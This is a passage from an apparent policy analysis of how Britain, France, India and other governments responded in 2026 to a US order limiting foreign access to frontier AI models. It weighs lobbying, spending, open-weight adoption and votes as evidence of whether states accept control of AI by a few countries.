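Britain asked for its place back and did not publicly challenge America's right to decide. This fits acceptance and acquiescence equally well, because a government that resented the decision but relied on American models, intelligence and weapons would also have lobbied quietly. The lobbying is therefore probably almost no evidence for one over the other. Britain's response if the lobbying had failed would have been more revealing, but the administration gave way within about two weeks.

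On 13 October Britain and Canada announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) that they would share more information about the risks of advanced AI and explore coordinated testing. The partnership began in 2024, and renewing it doesn't reduce their need for American models to test, though it could be insurance against another American refusal. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the announcement, Canada's prime minister had signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September. Judging by its title, the call supports restriction, and governments that disagree about who should be in charge could all sign it.

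### Money promised and money spent

Several governments responded to the order by talking about their own AI industries. Macron said at Evian that France would increase funding for its companies in case cooperation broke down. Bitter (2026) argues in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the other G7 members intend to cooperate with the United States while becoming less dependent on it, and that they are directing hundreds of billions of dollars to this end.

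The dates and purposes of these programmes make them weaker evidence of a reaction to the order. Bitter's examples include InvestAI, which the European Commission announced in February 2025, and PROQCIMA, an even older French quantum computing programme. The Commission also presented its latest plans for European AI, cloud computing and chips before 12 June. At most, the programmes show that Europeans were already worried about dependence.

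Much of the money is also private. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, describes a plan by the Japanese investor SoftBank to put up to €75 billion into French data centres, and €93 billion of pledges from France's annual event for foreign investors. The article appeared on the Monday after the order, so investors almost certainly began arranging these sums before the order. SoftBank's plan to invest "up to" €75 billion commits it to very little, and because the company expects to make a profit, the investment is not a sacrifice on France's behalf.

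Spending counts as revealed behaviour only if the government has spent its own money. Researchers should record the amounts announced, approved by parliament and paid as three separate figures, and compare each with the government's plans before 12 June. If a government had planned to spend €10 billion and raised this to €12 billion in July, only the extra €2 billion could be a response to the order.

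Even real spending has explanations other than rejection of American control. Suppose a national model costs a government €2 billion over five years and brings €1.4 billion in jobs, sales and skills, leaving a net cost of €0.6 billion. Suppose the government also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing access to American models in that time, and that having its own would then save it €6 billion. The expected saving is €0.6 billion, which equals the net cost. A government that considered American control rightful would therefore spend the same amount.

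A government that spends nothing on a national model hasn't necessarily accepted American control. The *Economist* editorial points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and it considers a state-backed effort to catch up doomed. Most governments couldn't build such a model if they tried. More countries could build data centres, but according to the editorial, British and Indian projects typically wait three years for a grid connection, and South Korean and German ones about six months longer. A government that decided in June 2026 to build its own computing capacity would have had little of it by December.

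### Switching to open-weight models

Using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a cheaper way to protect against losing access. Nobody can switch off a copy on a user's own computers, though the developer can stop releasing new versions.

In India, lawyers and executives told Business Standard that companies should use a wider range of suppliers and invest more in such models. Some of them sell services related to this advice. Indian companies had already been using American and Chinese models for two years, choosing them on capability, price and performance, so a company running a Chinese open-weight model in August may already have been running it in May.

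Because the order was short-lived, a better comparison is possible. Companies that only needed a working tool would have left Fable on 12 June and returned in July, while those that feared another cut-off would have kept paying for a fallback, even a worse one, after Fable was back. Usage records from before, during and after the shutdown could show how many did each. But these records would measure fear of dependence, and a company can fear a cut-off without disputing the United States' right to order one.

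### The measures side by side

The table applies the measures from earlier sections to the events of 2026.

| Indicator | What happened | If a state accepts control by a few | If it does not | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Polls mostly measured trust in regulators | People call the controllers' position justified even without access | People call it unjustified even with access | Feelings about America or China |
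| Leaders' speeches | Requests for access, complaints about unilateral action | Complaints are about terms | Complaints are about who decides | Bargaining, voters at home |
| Joint statements | The G7 text left out access | It signs | It may still sign | The United States could block the text |
| UN vote | 79 states backed Russia's text against monopolies | It votes no or abstains | It votes yes | Views of Russia, wish for aid |
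| Request for trusted-partner status | Several delegations raised it | It asks for access only | It asks for a vote too, or stays away | Urgent need for the models |
| Deals with a controller | Britain signed one on military AI | It cooperates without needing a reward | It cooperates only for a reward | Dependence on an ally |
| Public money for national AI | Mostly plans and private pledges | It spends no more than industry and insurance justify | It spends more, even with secure access | Prestige, lobbying by local firms |
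| Open-weight models | Advisers recommended them | Users return when access does | Users stay with a weaker model | Price, privacy, fear of a cut-off |

In most rows, a state that accepts control by a few and one that doesn't could easily behave the same way. The rows on money and requests for access are the most promising, because the two kinds of state should behave differently once their practical needs are met. In 2026 those needs were not met, so every government had a practical reason to complain, whether or not it accepted the arrangement.

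### An offer that would separate the motives

A government that asks to be a trusted partner may want only access to the models, or it may also want a say in who else gets them. A government that funds its own model may fear losing access to other countries' models, want a domestic AI industry, or reject control by a few. Governments' responses to different offers could help distinguish these motives.

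| Main motive | Offered guaranteed access without a say | Offered a say without special access |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the models | Accepts and stops complaining | Shows little interest |
| Fears a cut-off | Accepts and cuts spending on a fallback | Is interested, since it could oppose cut-offs |
| Wants an industry | Accepts and keeps funding its own firms | Shows little interest |
| Rejects control by a few | May accept, but keeps demanding a say | Accepts |

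All four kinds of government might take the guaranteed access, because even one that considers the arrangement unjust has banks and hospitals to protect. What they did afterwards would be more useful evidence. If India got guaranteed access and stopped asking for broad and inclusive access for others, it probably objected to its own exclusion. If it kept pressing for countries that were still shut out, its objection was more likely to be principled, though it might also want to be seen as leading the Global South.

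The second offer is needed to distinguish a government that wants an industry from one that rejects control by a few, since both might keep funding their own models after the first offer. Only the government that rejects control by a few should care much about having a vote. Most governments probably have several of these motives, so their responses would be less clear-cut than those in the table.

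A refusal of the first offer would also be ambiguous, because the government might not believe the guarantee. Between June and October 2026, the United States barred foreigners from two models, restored their access, asked companies to withhold new models from Britain, and then withdrew the request. After that, an ally could reasonably doubt a promise of permanent access, whatever it thought of America's right to decide.

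The guarantee would be more credible if the partner country held something the controllers needed. The *Economist* editorial mentions possible agreements in which AI developers promise a country the same models America gets in return for data centres. The country could then threaten the developer's computing capacity if it lost access to the models, though this might not deter the American government. If countries sign such agreements, researchers could check whether they keep paying for national models and asking for a say in who else gets access.
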